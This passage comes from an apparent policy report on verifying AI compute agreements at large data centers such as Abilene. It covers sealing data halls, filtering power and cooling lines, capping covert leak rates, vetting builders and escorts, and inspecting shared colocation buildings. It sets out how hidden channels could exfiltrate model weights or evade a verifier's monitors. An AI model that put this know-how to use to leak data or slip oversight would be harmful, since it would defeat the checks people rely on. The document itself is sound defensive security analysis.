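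| Equipment | Can it stay outside a sealed hall? | Who services it | What crosses the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold plates and rack pipes | No | Repair technicians | Nothing, if there is a heat exchanger at the wall |
| Heat exchanger | At the wall | Cooling staff | Water pipes on one side |
| Chillers and main pumps | Yes | Cooling staff and contractors | Possibly control wiring |
| Substations | Yes | Utility crews and contractors | Nothing directly |
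| Turbines and generators | Yes | Power plant staff | Nothing directly |
| Transformers and batteries | Yes, at the price of more cables | Electricians | Power cables |
| Rack power supplies | No | Repair technicians | Power cables |

Chillers and pumps adjust to conditions in the hall. If they rely on sensors inside it, the wires from those sensors are data links through the wall. ODNI requires the operator of a SCIF to list every outside connection to its building systems, including any remote monitoring or control. A data hall's operator might be able to eliminate the sensor wires by measuring the temperature and pressure of the returning water outside the wall. Any wires that remained would have to pass through the verifier's gateway, like the network cables.

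### Filters, bends and breaks

Even if a verifier monitors every network cable, a hidden signal could travel along a pipe, a power cable or an air duct. The SCIF rules address this risk but leave much to the specialist who reviews each design. The *In Compliance Magazine* article *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* points out that the rules call for a radio barrier only where one is needed, and set no requirements for shielded doors, filters or air vents. Builders also damage the barrier when they put foil between two layers of wallboard and drive screws through it.

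The armed forces have a stricter model for entire buildings. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-188-125-1* (1998) covers command and communications sites that must survive the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. It provides for a shield around the facility, an entry area for penetrations, and protective devices with acceptance tests for doors, pipes and ventilation. According to Baker's *MIL-STD-188-125-1, High-Altitude EMP Protection for Fixed Ground-Based Facilities*, it also sets minimum tests for the completed facility. These sites show that builders can shield a working facility with pipes and cables running into it. They are weaker evidence for a data hall, because their shields keep a pulse out and their owners are not trying to defeat the shields.

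The design that Cankaya published for the MIRI Technical Governance Team in May 2026 applies similar treatments to an eight-rack pod whose owner may be cheating. Its power cables have filters that let the 60-cycle current through and block faster variations. A filter that cut off too close to 60 cycles would waste power, so commercial models let through frequencies into the thousands of cycles per second. Cankaya calculates that with filters alone, a pod's 64 power cables could still carry between 640 kilobits and 4.3 megabits a second. The design therefore adds a device to each cable that puts random noise on the line and monitors it for other signals. Cankaya expects this to reduce the capacity to tens of bits a second per cable.

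Air passes through metal conduits with at least two right-angle bends, which leave no straight path through. Honeycomb meshes of narrow metal channels let air through but block most radio waves. Both slow the airflow. The Department of Defense warns SCIF designers that sound baffles can significantly change the design of a ventilation system because the fans have to push against them. It also warns that ducts with right-angle bends can need extra space above the ceiling.

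Crusoe's cooling pipes are mostly carbon steel and copper, which conduct electricity. ODNI's standard remedies for metal pipes are to insert a nonconductive section or ground the pipe. But water still runs through a plastic section, and ordinary cooling water conducts a little. Cankaya's approach is to ground the water and let it fall through air inside a transparent tank, where an inspector can see that nothing bridges the gap.

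A pod producing about a megawatt of heat would need about 25 liters of falling water a second. The tank would also break the sealed loop that Crusoe relies on, so air would get into the water and pumps would have to restore its pressure. Operators would probably object to this more than to anything else in the design, and a prototype would show whether the objection is justified.

### Limiting leaks instead of eliminating them

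Cankaya doesn't try to stop every signal. The aim is to hold hidden traffic to a few kilobits a second, because removing the last of it would make the defenses much more expensive and complex. The argument rests on a standard result in information theory:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry data. B is the width of the available frequency band, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. Shielding and filters reduce S. Sensors do too, because a cheater has to keep the signal weak to avoid detection. Random noise from the verifier's equipment raises N. To limit a channel one gigahertz wide to one kilobit per second, the noise has to be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal.

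Some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion. Cankaya proposes less shielding than this, because bringing a pod's airflow, power and fiber through such an enclosure would be complicated. The design combines a cheaper enclosure with noise and sensors. It leaves some channels, such as heat, untreated because physical limits keep them slow.

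In Cankaya's example, copying a 70-billion-parameter model at 5 kilobits a second takes about three and a half years, because the model takes up 560 billion bits at one byte per parameter. Such a link would also be far too slow for groups of chips to train a model together in the usual way.

The calculation is right, but the limit has to hold for the whole site. If each of Abilene's roughly 790 pods leaked 5 kilobits a second and someone could combine the streams, the total would be about 4 megabits a second, enough to copy the model in less than two days. Each pod's leak would first have to leave the building, so a second barrier at the building or campus edge matters a great deal. The allowance for each pod is also tight, because its 64 power cables alone, at 30 bits a second each, would use about 2 of the 5 kilobits.

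Slow leaks can also carry valuable data much smaller than a model. Five kilobits a second is about 600 characters of plain text a second, enough to leak an encryption key in a fraction of a second or send a hidden user a chatbot's answers faster than anyone could read them. Cankaya argues that these rates are nearly useless for secretly spreading a model's work across several locations, especially if the verifier regularly wipes the machines' memory. But to catch a model that runs entirely inside one pod and answers a few outsiders, the verifier would have to account for what the chips were doing.

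Cankaya also assumes that the list of possible channels is complete, but concedes that this is a strong claim and asks critics to challenge it. Nobody has built the system or tried to break it. If time were short, Cankaya would first defend against leaks through radio emissions and power lines, which could carry a lot of data even without special hardware hidden in the servers, and add the other defenses later.

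### Fires and emergency crews

Fire exits are easier to seal than pipes because they normally stay shut. The Department of Defense requires emergency exits from its secure spaces to be alarmed at all times and to have no handle or lock on the outside. Where the fire code allows, it also recommends delayed-exit hardware, which holds a door shut for a short time after someone pushes it. ODNI requires emergency drills at least once a year. If staff used every exit in a drill, inspectors would have to replace 120 to 320 seals across Abilene's eight buildings, a small job they could schedule.

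Emergencies are harder because firefighters can't wait for an inspector. ODNI's rules allow emergency crews and their equipment into a SCIF, with escorts "to the degree practical", and call for anyone who sees secrets to sign a statement afterward if feasible. These rules protect a government's secrets reasonably well, since firefighters are unlikely to be spies. They do much less for a verifier who suspects the building's owner, because the owner could set off the alarm and send in its own people dressed as a crew.

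The verifier would probably have to treat any hall a crew entered as open and inspect it again before relying on its seals. Cameras with their own batteries would help by recording what the crew did, as long as smoke didn't block the view. Pod enclosures would also help, since a crew dealing with an electrical fire at one end of a hall might leave most pod doors untouched. The two sides would need to agree on these steps in advance, or an operator could call every new inspection harassment.

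### When secure zones share pipes

The central utility hall in each Abilene building presumably serves all four data halls. The Department of Defense advises almost the reverse for large facilities, with the most secure area in the center, on an upper floor or in the basement. The Abilene layout still works if each data hall has its own boundary, because the utility hall is then outside all four. But if the boundary is the building shell, all the electricians and pump mechanics work inside it.

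Sharing these systems also links halls that are supposed to be separate. The SL5 draft requires openings for ventilation, power and fire suppression to keep a Red Zone's perimeter intact, but Thiergart and colleagues leave open how to isolate the systems behind those openings when several Red Zones share them. A pipe that runs from one hall to the next could carry a hidden signal between them even if no signal could leave the building. This matters if the verifier, to prevent groups of chips from training a large model together, has limited how fast they can exchange data.

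The simplest solution would be to give each hall its own chillers, transformers and fire pipes, but then each hall would also need its own spares. In a shared plant, one spare chiller or transformer can back up several halls. A cheaper option is to keep the shared plant and treat every hall wall as a boundary, with its own heat exchanger, power filters and breaks in the pipes. Fire pipes may be easier to isolate than cooling pipes, because some systems keep them empty until a fire starts, so there is no water to carry a signal.

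### Tampering and sabotage

Everything so far concerns tampering, in which someone secretly changes a hall or gets data past its walls. A saboteur instead tries to stop the hall from working, and can do so without going inside by attacking the chillers, substations and turbines that designers move outside the boundary to make sealing easier.

Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East in March and caused temporary outages. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, told the outlet that an attacker who compromised systems such as cooling or fire suppression could shut down all the computers. Some operators are building their own substations to reduce their exposure.

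If all the chillers at one Abilene building stopped while the chips kept running, the million gallons in its cooling loop would warm by 10°C in about 25 minutes. An attacker would have to disable most of the chillers to cause this, because losing a few would only reduce capacity. The substations are probably a weaker point because they have few large transformers. The larger substation opened partly with temporary units because permanent ones were hard to get, so replacing a destroyed transformer could take months. The campus's gas turbines could supply only about 30 percent of its full load.

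Under the SL5 draft, the SCIF rules a company has to follow depend partly on whether it wants protection only against theft of model weights and keys or also against sabotage. A verifier has less reason than a company worried about sabotage to guard the outdoor equipment, because wrecking a chiller can't hide a banned training run. An outage would still matter to the verifier if it cut power to the cameras or brought repair crews into the halls.

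Inspections could make sabotage easier, because a rival state that had mapped every pipe, cable and transformer would know what to attack in a war. This is a strong argument for drawing the boundary close to the chips, since inspectors who check the openings in a hall wall need to know what passes through them but don't need plans of the substation.

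## Can thousands of workers and contractors be controlled?

Most people who have worked at Abilene were builders, who needed to be on site for months and will never need to return. The staff who run the finished buildings are far fewer but will come and go for years. A security manager or a verifier would control these groups in different ways, and doing so is harder when both are on site at once.

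### How many people work there

In January 2025 Crusoe told Bloomberg News that it had over 1,000 construction workers at Abilene and expected more than 100 permanent jobs, though city documents guaranteed only 57. Forecasts of the construction peak soon rose to nearly 5,000 workers. By September more than 6,000 were commuting to the site each day, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI and Oracle show off Stargate AI data centre in Texas* (2025). Two months later Crusoe thanked 7,000 workers who came "every day", in a post quoted in w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas*.

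The totals for the whole project are less clear. *Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs* (Chow, 2026) reports some 8,000 people and 20 million hours of work, while *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026) reports 9,000 construction jobs. Both figures come from Oracle, which may have counted at different dates or included different buildings.

Forecasts of the permanent staff have varied even more. *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City* (Chow, 2026) reports that tax agreements require over 400 employees. In 2025 Oracle forecast nearly 1,700 jobs, counting a nearby expansion, and in August 2026 it forecast 1,000. Neither Oracle nor Crusoe seems to have published how many people work there now. Companies told JLARC, the audit body of Virginia's legislature, that a typical data center of 250,000 square feet may have about 50 full-time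 workers. That ratio gives about 780 for Abilene's 3.9 million square feet, which suggests that 1,000 is plausible.

Microsoft has published better figures for its campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Microsoft (2026) reports that nearly 10,000 construction workers worked on the first facility over two years and that nearly 550 full-time employees now support it. *Made in Wisconsin* gives a daily peak of more than 3,000 builders. OpenAI (2026) has given forecasts for a much larger campus in Pike County, Ohio, with about 8 gigawatts of IT power.

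| Campus | Builders on site at the peak | Builders in total | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | 6,000–7,000 a day | 8,000–9,000 | 1,000 expected |
| Mount Pleasant, first facility | over 3,000 a day | nearly 10,000 | nearly 550 in June 2026 |
| Pike County (planned) | not published | 35,000 jobs over six years | 2,500 expected |

At Mount Pleasant, the total number of construction workers was about three times the daily peak, so vetting them all would have meant checking about three people for each job on site at the peak. The permanent staff should be easier to manage as campuses grow. The forecasts work out to about 1,200 people per gigawatt of IT power at Abilene and about 310 at Pike County.

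JLARC's sources said that about half of a data center's full-time workers are contract workers, which would be about 500 of Abilene's 1,000. That figure excludes technicians who come for a day to repair a chip, a chiller or a transformer, and counts of them are harder to find.

### Builders next to running chips

Oracle began delivering racks to Abilene in June 2025, and by the end of September the campus was running early training and inference, according to Crusoe (2025). Construction continued for at least another 13 months. In a satellite image from 26 September, Epoch AI found cars parked neatly beside Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment still surrounding Building 2. Five of the ten gas turbines were unfinished. Epoch AI estimates that Building 2 opened in December, Buildings 3 and 4 in May 2026, and Buildings 5 and 6 by September.

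Construction workers will not leave these campuses soon. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation lists Microsoft's first building there, Building 9, on the south side of the existing site, and it should be finished in April 2027. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin Public Radio reports that a second data center is being built next to the first and is due by 2028. The village board has approved site plans for up to 15 more, which Microsoft could build over the next decade, so construction may continue after the first chips wear out.

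The workers are also employed by many different companies. Rosendin, the electrical contractor, had about 1,800 workers at Abilene at its peak, and its West Texas crews came from 37 states, according to Bernstein. Chow describes how responsibility for workers' safety is spread down a chain of contractors and subcontractors. Responsibility for security could easily spread the same way. A stranger with a hard hat and a plausible errand would not stand out among 6,000 workers.

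Abilene's builders were also in a hurry. A subcontractor told federal safety investigators that its employees had been rushing to finish when 1,400 pounds of glass panels fell on a worker. Guards who stopped crews for questions or inspected their work before they closed a wall would add delays to an already rushed schedule.

### The embassy in Moscow

The United States learned in Moscow how hard it is to secure a building that someone else has built. Under a 1972 agreement, Soviet contractors began building the new American embassy offices in 1979. They cast concrete sections in their own plants, where no American could watch. American officials expected to find and remove any listening devices later, but they found devices embedded in the structure itself, and in August 1985 they shut the Soviet workers out of the unfinished building.

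U.S. officials then argued for years about what to do, and President Reagan recommended tearing the building down. American crews eventually removed the top two floors and built four new ones with materials from the United States. The building opened in 2000, 21 years after construction started.

A verifier at a finished AI campus would be worse off than the Americans were in 1985, because they at least controlled the building and could cut into it. But the American solution is encouraging. They stopped trying to clean the whole structure and built a smaller trusted space on top of it. Cankaya's pod enclosures apply the same idea inside a data hall.

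### How governments guard a building site

The SCIF rules are meant to prevent a repeat of the bugging of the US embassy in Moscow by controlling construction from the start. Before the government awards a contract, the site security manager writes a construction security plan for the accrediting official to approve. The plan can include identity checks, random searches, vehicle inspections and a list of banned items such as cameras. In the United States, the builders must generally be "US persons", which mainly means citizens and permanent residents.

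Overseas, the rules also cover materials. In high-threat countries, builders may have to ship sensitive materials from the United States in secure containers, or pick them at random from a local supplier's stock so that nobody knows in advance which ones to tamper with. Guards then watch the materials in a locked storage area until crews need them.

Applying all of this at Abilene would have changed how Crusoe's contractors built it. One electrician told Chow that the site had undocumented workers. Crusoe denies this and says it hires only people authorized to work in the United States, but it would need to prove that for every subcontractor. The Texas Tribune reports that data centers already draw on a limited pool of licensed electricians, and admitting only vetted ones would shrink that pool further.

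Like the precast concrete in Moscow, some parts of a modern campus are made off site. A Rosendin subsidiary in McKinney, Texas, prefabricated 60 percent of the electrical infrastructure, so inspectors watching only the building site would have missed most of that work. A verifier would need inspectors at the factory too. This is one part of construction where ordinary seals would work well, because a finished module is a closed box that nobody needs to open until it reaches the site.

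### Who may enter under the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft sorts everyone at an AI company into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of model weights. Thiergart and colleagues allow only SenL-5 staff to enter a Red Zone unescorted, and they require two authorized people to be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and people at SenL-4, must be escorted continuously by a SenL-5 holder, and the company must log everything they do.

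The draft rule seems to be written for a small group of custodians. A technician who replaces power supplies in a data hall never needs to handle the weights, but the rule would require that technician to be vetted like a custodian or to work with one nearby. On a gigawatt campus, this requirement would affect hundreds of people.

### How many entrance lanes?

The number of lanes a gate needs is a simple division:

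lanes = arrivals per minute ÷ people each lane can admit per minute

If 6,000 builders arrive within an hour, 100 people reach the gates every minute. A guard who spends 15 seconds on each person admits four a minute, so the site needs 25 lanes. A proper bag search might take a minute per person, which would raise the number of lanes to 100. Such a rush is plausible, since Chow reports that data center workers clog the highway to the site every morning. For the permanent staff, the figures in the table are based on half of the expected 1,000 arriving in the same hour.

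| Who arrives | People per hour | Lanes at 15 seconds each | Lanes at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All builders in one hour | 6,000 | 25 | 100 |
| Builders spread over three hours | 2,000 | 9 | 34 |
| Half the permanent staff | 500 | 3 | 9 |

Even 25 lanes is fewer than large stadiums open for a game, and staggered shifts would reduce the number to nine. The slower searches matter most on the way out, when someone could be carrying chips. The simplest remedy would be to ban bags and have crews leave their tools on the site. Lanes add expense and inconvenience, but they don't make a large campus impossible to control.

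### How many escorts?

Escorts are a bigger problem. The SL5 draft sets no ratio of escorts to visitors, and under the SCIF rules the site security manager decides case by case. The figures here are based on the assumption that one escort can watch five people.

If the whole campus were a single Red Zone during construction, 6,000 builders would need 1,200 escorts at a time. That is more people than Oracle expects to employ there permanently, and all of them would need the highest level of vetting. If each building had its own boundary instead, only crews entering a live building would need escorts. A crew of 50 installing new pipes in one would need ten.

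Repairs are more manageable. At about 70 repairs a day, if each takes two hours and needs two SenL-5 escorts, the campus would use 280 escort-hours a day. If each escort spends six hours of a shift in the halls, the site would need about 47 escorts on duty each day and perhaps 75 on the payroll. If the technicians were themselves at SenL-5, they could work in pairs, and the second technician would be the only extra labor.

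The total depends heavily on how a company reads "at all times". If it means whenever anyone is inside, the estimate above holds. If it means two people must be in every data hall day and night, Abilene's 32 halls need 64 posts. Filling one post around the clock takes nearly five people, so the campus would need about 300, more than half the number of staff at Mount Pleasant.

Inspection by a rival state would add people to each repair. The verifier would not rely on the operator's vetting, so it would want its own inspector present. The operator would regard that inspector as a likely spy and assign an escort. Replacing one circuit board could then involve a technician, an inspector and two SenL-5 staff. The two-person rule would be more useful to a verifier if each side supplied one of the pair, but the operator would then have to let a foreign inspector into a Red Zone as an authorized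 person.

### What private vetting can't find

A company can ask its staff most of the questions the government asks. Under the SL5 draft, everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's form for security clearances. The company also interviews people at the top two levels and their references. It rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Rules on foreign contacts and second jobs apply from SenL-3, and staff must give notice of travel from SenL-4.

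The company can't check the answers as thoroughly as the government can, because it has no access to intelligence files or most law enforcement databases. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited and say that companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws to improve it. They also leave open how to screen people who are not US citizens, and how much monitoring is feasible in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

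Having the government vet everyone would be slow. Oracle's figures work out to an average of 2,500 hours per builder, or less than ten months at the 60-hour weeks one electrician described to Chow. US top secret clearances have recently taken well over half a year on average. Many builders would finish their work about when their clearances came through, so full clearances make sense only for permanent staff and the few builders who close up walls or connect equipment.

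The two-person rule compensates for some vetting failures, but less well as the staff grows. Suppose 1 percent of the people at SenL-5 secretly work for a foreign government. Among 300 people, that is three. If managers pair people at random every shift, two of the three would work together about once in 100 shifts, and the government that recruited them could tell them in advance what to do. Fixed pairs would probably keep the spies apart, but each pair would have years to become friends or corrupt each other. At the same rate, a staff of 30 would probably include no spies. This is the best argument for having few people at the top level, even if each of them spends more time escorting others.

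### Keeping builders and chips apart

The cheapest remedy is a second fence around the running buildings. The SCIF rules already call for barriers between construction crews and working areas during renovations. At a campus, builders could have their own gates, parking lots and roads, and never come within a few hundred feet of a running building. A verifier would still have to watch the inner fence, but would check hundreds of people at its few gates instead of thousands.

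A fence can't completely separate construction from the operating buildings, because Crusoe planned the eight Abilene buildings to share a single network. Crews have to connect each new building to the ones already running, and they may have to dig near live cables and pipes. These jobs are few and predictable, so the operator could schedule them, use vetted workers and invite the verifier to watch.

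Occupying a campus in stages works well with a fence. The builders finish one building, the verifier inspects it, the contractors leave, and the chips arrive last. Abilene's buildings opened one or two at a time, so its schedule already suited this approach. The verifier would need access before the crews poured each slab and closed each wall, which means arriving about a year before the first chip.

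A stricter rule would keep every chip out until the last builder had left the campus. Based on Epoch AI's dates, Abilene would have lost about 1,140 building-days of computing under this rule, as much as all eight buildings produce in nearly five months. Mount Pleasant might have had to wait a decade for its chips. No company would accept such delays voluntarily, and a fence with staged occupation gives most of the same protection.

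### Running a campus with fewer visits

Once a building is running, the operator can reduce the number of people who go in, because software staff can work elsewhere. The SL5 draft allows remote offices, in San Francisco for example, to join the protected network over encrypted links, but each office has to meet the same building standards as the data center, so remote work still requires secure rooms. It also gives a verifier another data link to watch, and a link that lets engineers control the chips from another city is a poor fit for a sealed boundary.

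Grouping repairs would help more. On a 90-day schedule, technicians would find about eight failed machines waiting in each pod. Four technicians could fix them in about four hours while the same two escorts watched the whole group. Across the campus, escort time would fall from 280 hours a day to about 70. The special-purpose center that Comer and Young describe would need even fewer escorts.

Robots could in principle remove the need for most visits. A robot kept inside a pod with a stock of inspected spare parts could replace a failed board without anyone opening the door. It would have to handle heavy trays and liquid connections, and people would still have to repair it. The operator would control the robot, and a robot that can replace a circuit board can probably rewire the verifier's sensors too. A verifier would therefore want to inspect its software, limit its movements and keep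 a camera on it, much as it would with a technician. The robot's one clear advantage over a technician is that it never has to leave the pod, so it can't carry anything out.

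## What changes when several companies share a building?

OpenAI is the only user of the eight running buildings at Abilene, so a verifier could seal their doors and docks without disturbing anyone else's business. Many other companies use colocation, which means renting data center space, power and cooling from a landlord. Several tenants, some of them competitors, may share one building. A seal on a shared door affects all of them, and the company being checked may have no right to approve it.

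### From a cabinet to a campus

The smallest space a company can usually rent is a cabinet, a single rack with a locking door. Verizon (2024) offers one inside a cage shared with other customers. The next size up is a private cage. 11:11 Systems (2024) provides an area of raised floor enclosed by a locked metal fence and runs power cables to the racks. Such a fence keeps neighbors away from the equipment but does little to stop radio signals.

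Larger tenants rent a private hall with solid walls, or a whole building. Digital Realty, one of the biggest landlords, rents out space ranging from a single cabinet to a "cold shell", a bare building with a power connection, according to Morningstar's *Digital Realty Trust Inc*. A large cloud company that rents a shell can still own the chips, design the network and run the workload itself, according to Creative Strategies' *The Hyperscaler Capacity Partner Hierarchy*. A few tenants rent entire campuses. The property research firm Green Street counts Vantage's 1.4-gigawatt lease in West Texas as the first above a gigawatt.

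The table shows the usual division of control, though contracts vary.

| Rented space | Doors and docks | Cooling and power | Cameras | Network rooms | Who would have to agree to seals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cage | Tenant has the cage key, landlord the rest | Landlord | Mostly landlord | Landlord | Tenant for the cage, landlord for anything outside it |
| Private hall | Tenant controls the hall door, landlord the docks | Landlord | Tenant inside, landlord outside | Landlord | Both |
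| Whole building | Tenant | Landlord, or tenant in a bare shell | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant, plus landlord for walls and plant |
| Whole campus | Tenant | Landlord or a power company | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant, landlord and any separate plant owner |

Cage customers often have a license to use the space, which gives them fewer rights than a lease. Equinix, another large landlord, rents some of its buildings from other owners. A clause from one of those leases, in Law Insider's *Common use of Colocation Clause in Contracts*, ranks the rights of Equinix's customers below the lease and gives them no property interest. A customer in such a building could let inspectors seal its cage but could not promise them anything about the corridor outside.

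Resellers add more parties to a shared building. Verizon's cabinets are in Equinix buildings, and so is some of the equipment that HPE, a computer company, uses for its private cloud service. HPE's service terms require everyone to enter through Equinix's access controls, and they allow HPE's staff and subcontractors into HPE's space in an emergency or to do work for the customer. A seal on that space would need agreement from the customer, HPE and Equinix, and HPE's technicians could have good reasons to break it at short notice.

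### The chain of control at Abilene

Abilene's chain of companies is longer still, although each building has one user. Lancium, an energy company, supplied the site. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) describes its role as limited to land and power infrastructure. Crusoe built the data centers. The investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure own part of the project, according to Siegler, and Oracle has agreed to a 15-year lease. Oracle buys the chips and rents them to OpenAI.

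Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) reports a $3.4 billion joint venture for the first phase, with a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan. Lenders often have a say in major changes to a building that secures their loan.

A verifier would need both OpenAI and Oracle to agree before sealing a data hall. Oracle holds the lease and owns the chips, and a broken seal could interrupt OpenAI's work. The building's owners would probably have to approve anything fixed to the walls. The verifier might need Lancium's agreement only if the boundary included the substations.

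The companies involved also change. Data Center Dynamics reported that Oracle was originally going to lease the first buildings to Microsoft for OpenAI's use. That plan apparently ended when OpenAI announced its Stargate project in January 2025. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* that Microsoft came back as a neighbor in March 2026, taking over two additional buildings after OpenAI decided to put that capacity elsewhere. An agreement on seals would therefore have to bind whoever takes over a lease.

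Crusoe (2026) describes Microsoft's site as a dedicated campus with its own power plant and closed cooling loops. That makes it easy to draw a separate boundary around each company's buildings. A single fence around all ten buildings would put two competitors inside the same seal. The two sites still share a developer, and some of its staff may work on both. They are also close enough that a short underground fiber could connect them, so a verifier would want to search the ground between them.

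A verifier also could not reuse Abilene's agreement at OpenAI's other sites. In April, Epoch AI listed seven Stargate sites in the United States with six different developers. Oracle was to own the hardware at five and SoftBank at two. Sites that a company runs for itself may have co-owners too. According to Epoch AI, developers or outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centers and will own part of Meta's Hyperion.

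### A building with dozens of tenants

Digital Realty's Digital Dulles campus in Northern Virginia could eventually have 13 data centers, according to Axios' *What it's like inside the data centers powering the AI boom*. The company does not seem to publish the number of tenants there. Across the whole company, the 20 largest customers provided about 51 percent of recurring revenue at the end of 2025, and many smaller customers provided the rest, according to a filing quoted in Equibles' *DLR · Digital Realty Trust, Inc. · Debt*.

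Equinix has more than 10,000 customers in roughly 270 data centers. That would average about 37 customers per building if each used only one, but the actual average is higher because many use several.

Steele (2026), writing for the property company JLL in *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, says that an ordinary business typically needs between 500 kilowatts and 3 megawatts. At those sizes, a shared building with 103 megawatts, the same as one building at Abilene, could hold between 34 and about 200 tenants.

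The companies' security systems may not work together. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a guide for the Security Industry Association, describes access card readers so incompatible that shared sites have to install "reader farms". To compare a seal's log with the door records, a verifier might need data from several systems, including those of tenants who never signed the agreement. The guide also describes cameras mounted 18 feet up that the designers expected to recognize faces, so even a verifier that trusted the landlord couldn't count on the landlord's cameras to identify people.

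### How much AI computing is in rented space?

Published figures cover all data centers, and no one seems to separate out AI. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* estimates that the largest cloud and internet companies (hyperscalers) had 48 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025 and rented slightly over 40 percent of that. Other colocation customers had another 20 percent of world capacity. Together these figures imply that tenants use about 40 percent of world capacity.

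According to DC Byte's *Why the Future of Hyperscale Infrastructure Will Be Hybrid* (2026), Microsoft rents about 40 percent of its capacity, Amazon 30, Google 20 and Meta 12. Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent out AI chips to other companies, rent nearly all of their space. Across the ten companies in the study, rented space makes up about a third of running capacity and 44 percent of capacity committed or under construction.

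Renting is more common in North America. Data Center Frontier's *JLL* puts capacity there at 39 gigawatts at the end of 2025, with 19 in colocation and 20 in hyperscalers' own buildings. By August 2026, Steele counted 66 gigawatts under construction. Hyperscalers were building 28 of those for themselves, which left nearly 60 percent of the total for tenants.

Most of this new space is probably not shared. The law firm Mintz (2026) writes that developers build gigawatt campuses almost exclusively for hyperscalers. Carl Beardsley of JLL told ION Analytics (*JLL report plots course through choppy 2026 data center markets*) that many projects are no longer multi-tenant buildings because customers now lease several buildings at once.

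Nobody appears to publish the share of AI capacity in buildings with more than one tenant. Steele attributes 77 percent of 2026 tenant demand to hyperscalers, specialist AI cloud firms and AI companies. If the other 23 percent mostly goes into shared buildings and little of it is for AI, shared buildings probably hold a small minority of AI chips. This estimate could be too low, because the big companies sometimes rent single halls in shared buildings.

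### Do the small tenants matter?

A verifier could reasonably start with sites like Abilene and leave shared buildings for later. The Foundation for American Innovation similarly limited its study of security standards to data centers with a single owner and tenant, and it warns that other ownership models make the problem much more complicated.

This works only if the chips elsewhere can't do the forbidden work, and companies are learning to train models across several sites. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, cites Microsoft, which links separate data centers with dedicated fiber so that they can train a model together in near real time. That is weak evidence about cages, since few small tenants could pay for such links. But a lot of computing is outside the leading labs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more than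 10 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025.

Even a large user's equipment can be spread over several buildings. In November 2026 the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts across multiple US sites, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*. OpenAI is the only tenant of that equipment, but other companies could have equipment in the same buildings.

If an agreement sets a low limit, even a small tenant could reach it without spreading the work. At Abilene's ratio of computing to power, a 3-megawatt tenant could reach Scher and colleagues' proposed limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about 38 hours at full speed, or perhaps five days in practice. One rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a shared cage would also be about 11 times their cap on chips outside monitored facilities.

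If the limit were 10²⁷ calculations, the same tenant would need more than four years at full speed to reach it. A verifier could then ignore most cages, if it could be sure that tenants weren't pooling their chips.

### How governments rent protected space

Governments have rented commercial data center space for years. Under the US federal version of Equinix's standard terms, agencies license space that is subject to Equinix's own security policies. For more sensitive work, a government adds its own conditions. The General Services Administration, which rents offices for much of the US government, requires background checks for landlords' staff who regularly work unescorted in government space. An agency that builds a SCIF in a rented building must still meet the usual SCIF rules.

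Cloud services also have separation rules. For its more sensitive unclassified data, the US Department of Defense expects a cloud company to use hardware that is physically separate from hardware used by non-federal customers. Federal customers may share hardware with each other if software keeps them apart. Secret data needs dedicated hardware in a facility approved for classified work and run by people with clearances.

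These precedents show that landlords will accept demanding terms from a good customer. They also show how to make a tenant's space nearly self-contained, which would leave a verifier fewer shared openings to examine. But in these cases the government is the tenant, so it chooses the landlord and can move out. A verifier needs access to a building where the tenant may be cheating and the neighbors have not agreed to any terms.

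### Inspecting one tenant without exposing another

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared AI data centers. Users want to keep their data private, model owners want to protect their weights, and the operator has to protect the site from attacks by users and tenants. Tenants who share chips face the most direct risks. One tenant may be able to read data that another left in a chip's memory, or break out of the software that is supposed to separate them. Neighbors could also leak data through shared equipment or disrupt each other with deliberate surges of power or heat.

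An inspector would be a fourth party in a shared building, and some of the inspector's tools would collect secrets from tenants who aren't being inspected. A camera at the loading dock would record every tenant's deliveries, including a competitor's purchases. Power readings on a shared feed could reveal when a neighbor's machines were busy. The meet-me room may contain every tenant's fibers. Sensors that detect stray radio signals would also pick up signals from equipment in the next cage, which could belong to a bank or a government agency.

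Existing audit rights are too narrow to solve this. Under the contract between Equinix and Transport for London, a public body, only the customer, its outside auditors and any regulator with jurisdiction over it may take part in an audit, and they must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Equinix separately chooses and hires an auditor to certify each site every year. A rival state's inspectors would not count as a regulator with jurisdiction, and they would have difficulty signing a nondisclosure agreement if their job was to report to their own government.

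An operator in a shared building could also cheat by renting the cage next door through another company and passing a cable through the fence. A verifier that relied on the fence would have to look inside the neighboring cage to rule this out, and an honest neighbor would have good reason to refuse. A pod enclosure avoids most of this problem because inspectors can examine its panels and cables without knowing who rents the space around it.

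The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial model for rooms that inspectors do need to enter. Under "managed access", the inspected side can cover sensitive equipment and log off computers unrelated to the inspection, but it must then make reasonable efforts to answer the inspectors' questions some other way. A landlord could similarly screen off neighboring cages during an inspection. Screening them from cameras that run all year would be harder, so the cameras should point only at the regulated tenant's door.

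### Separating the tenants

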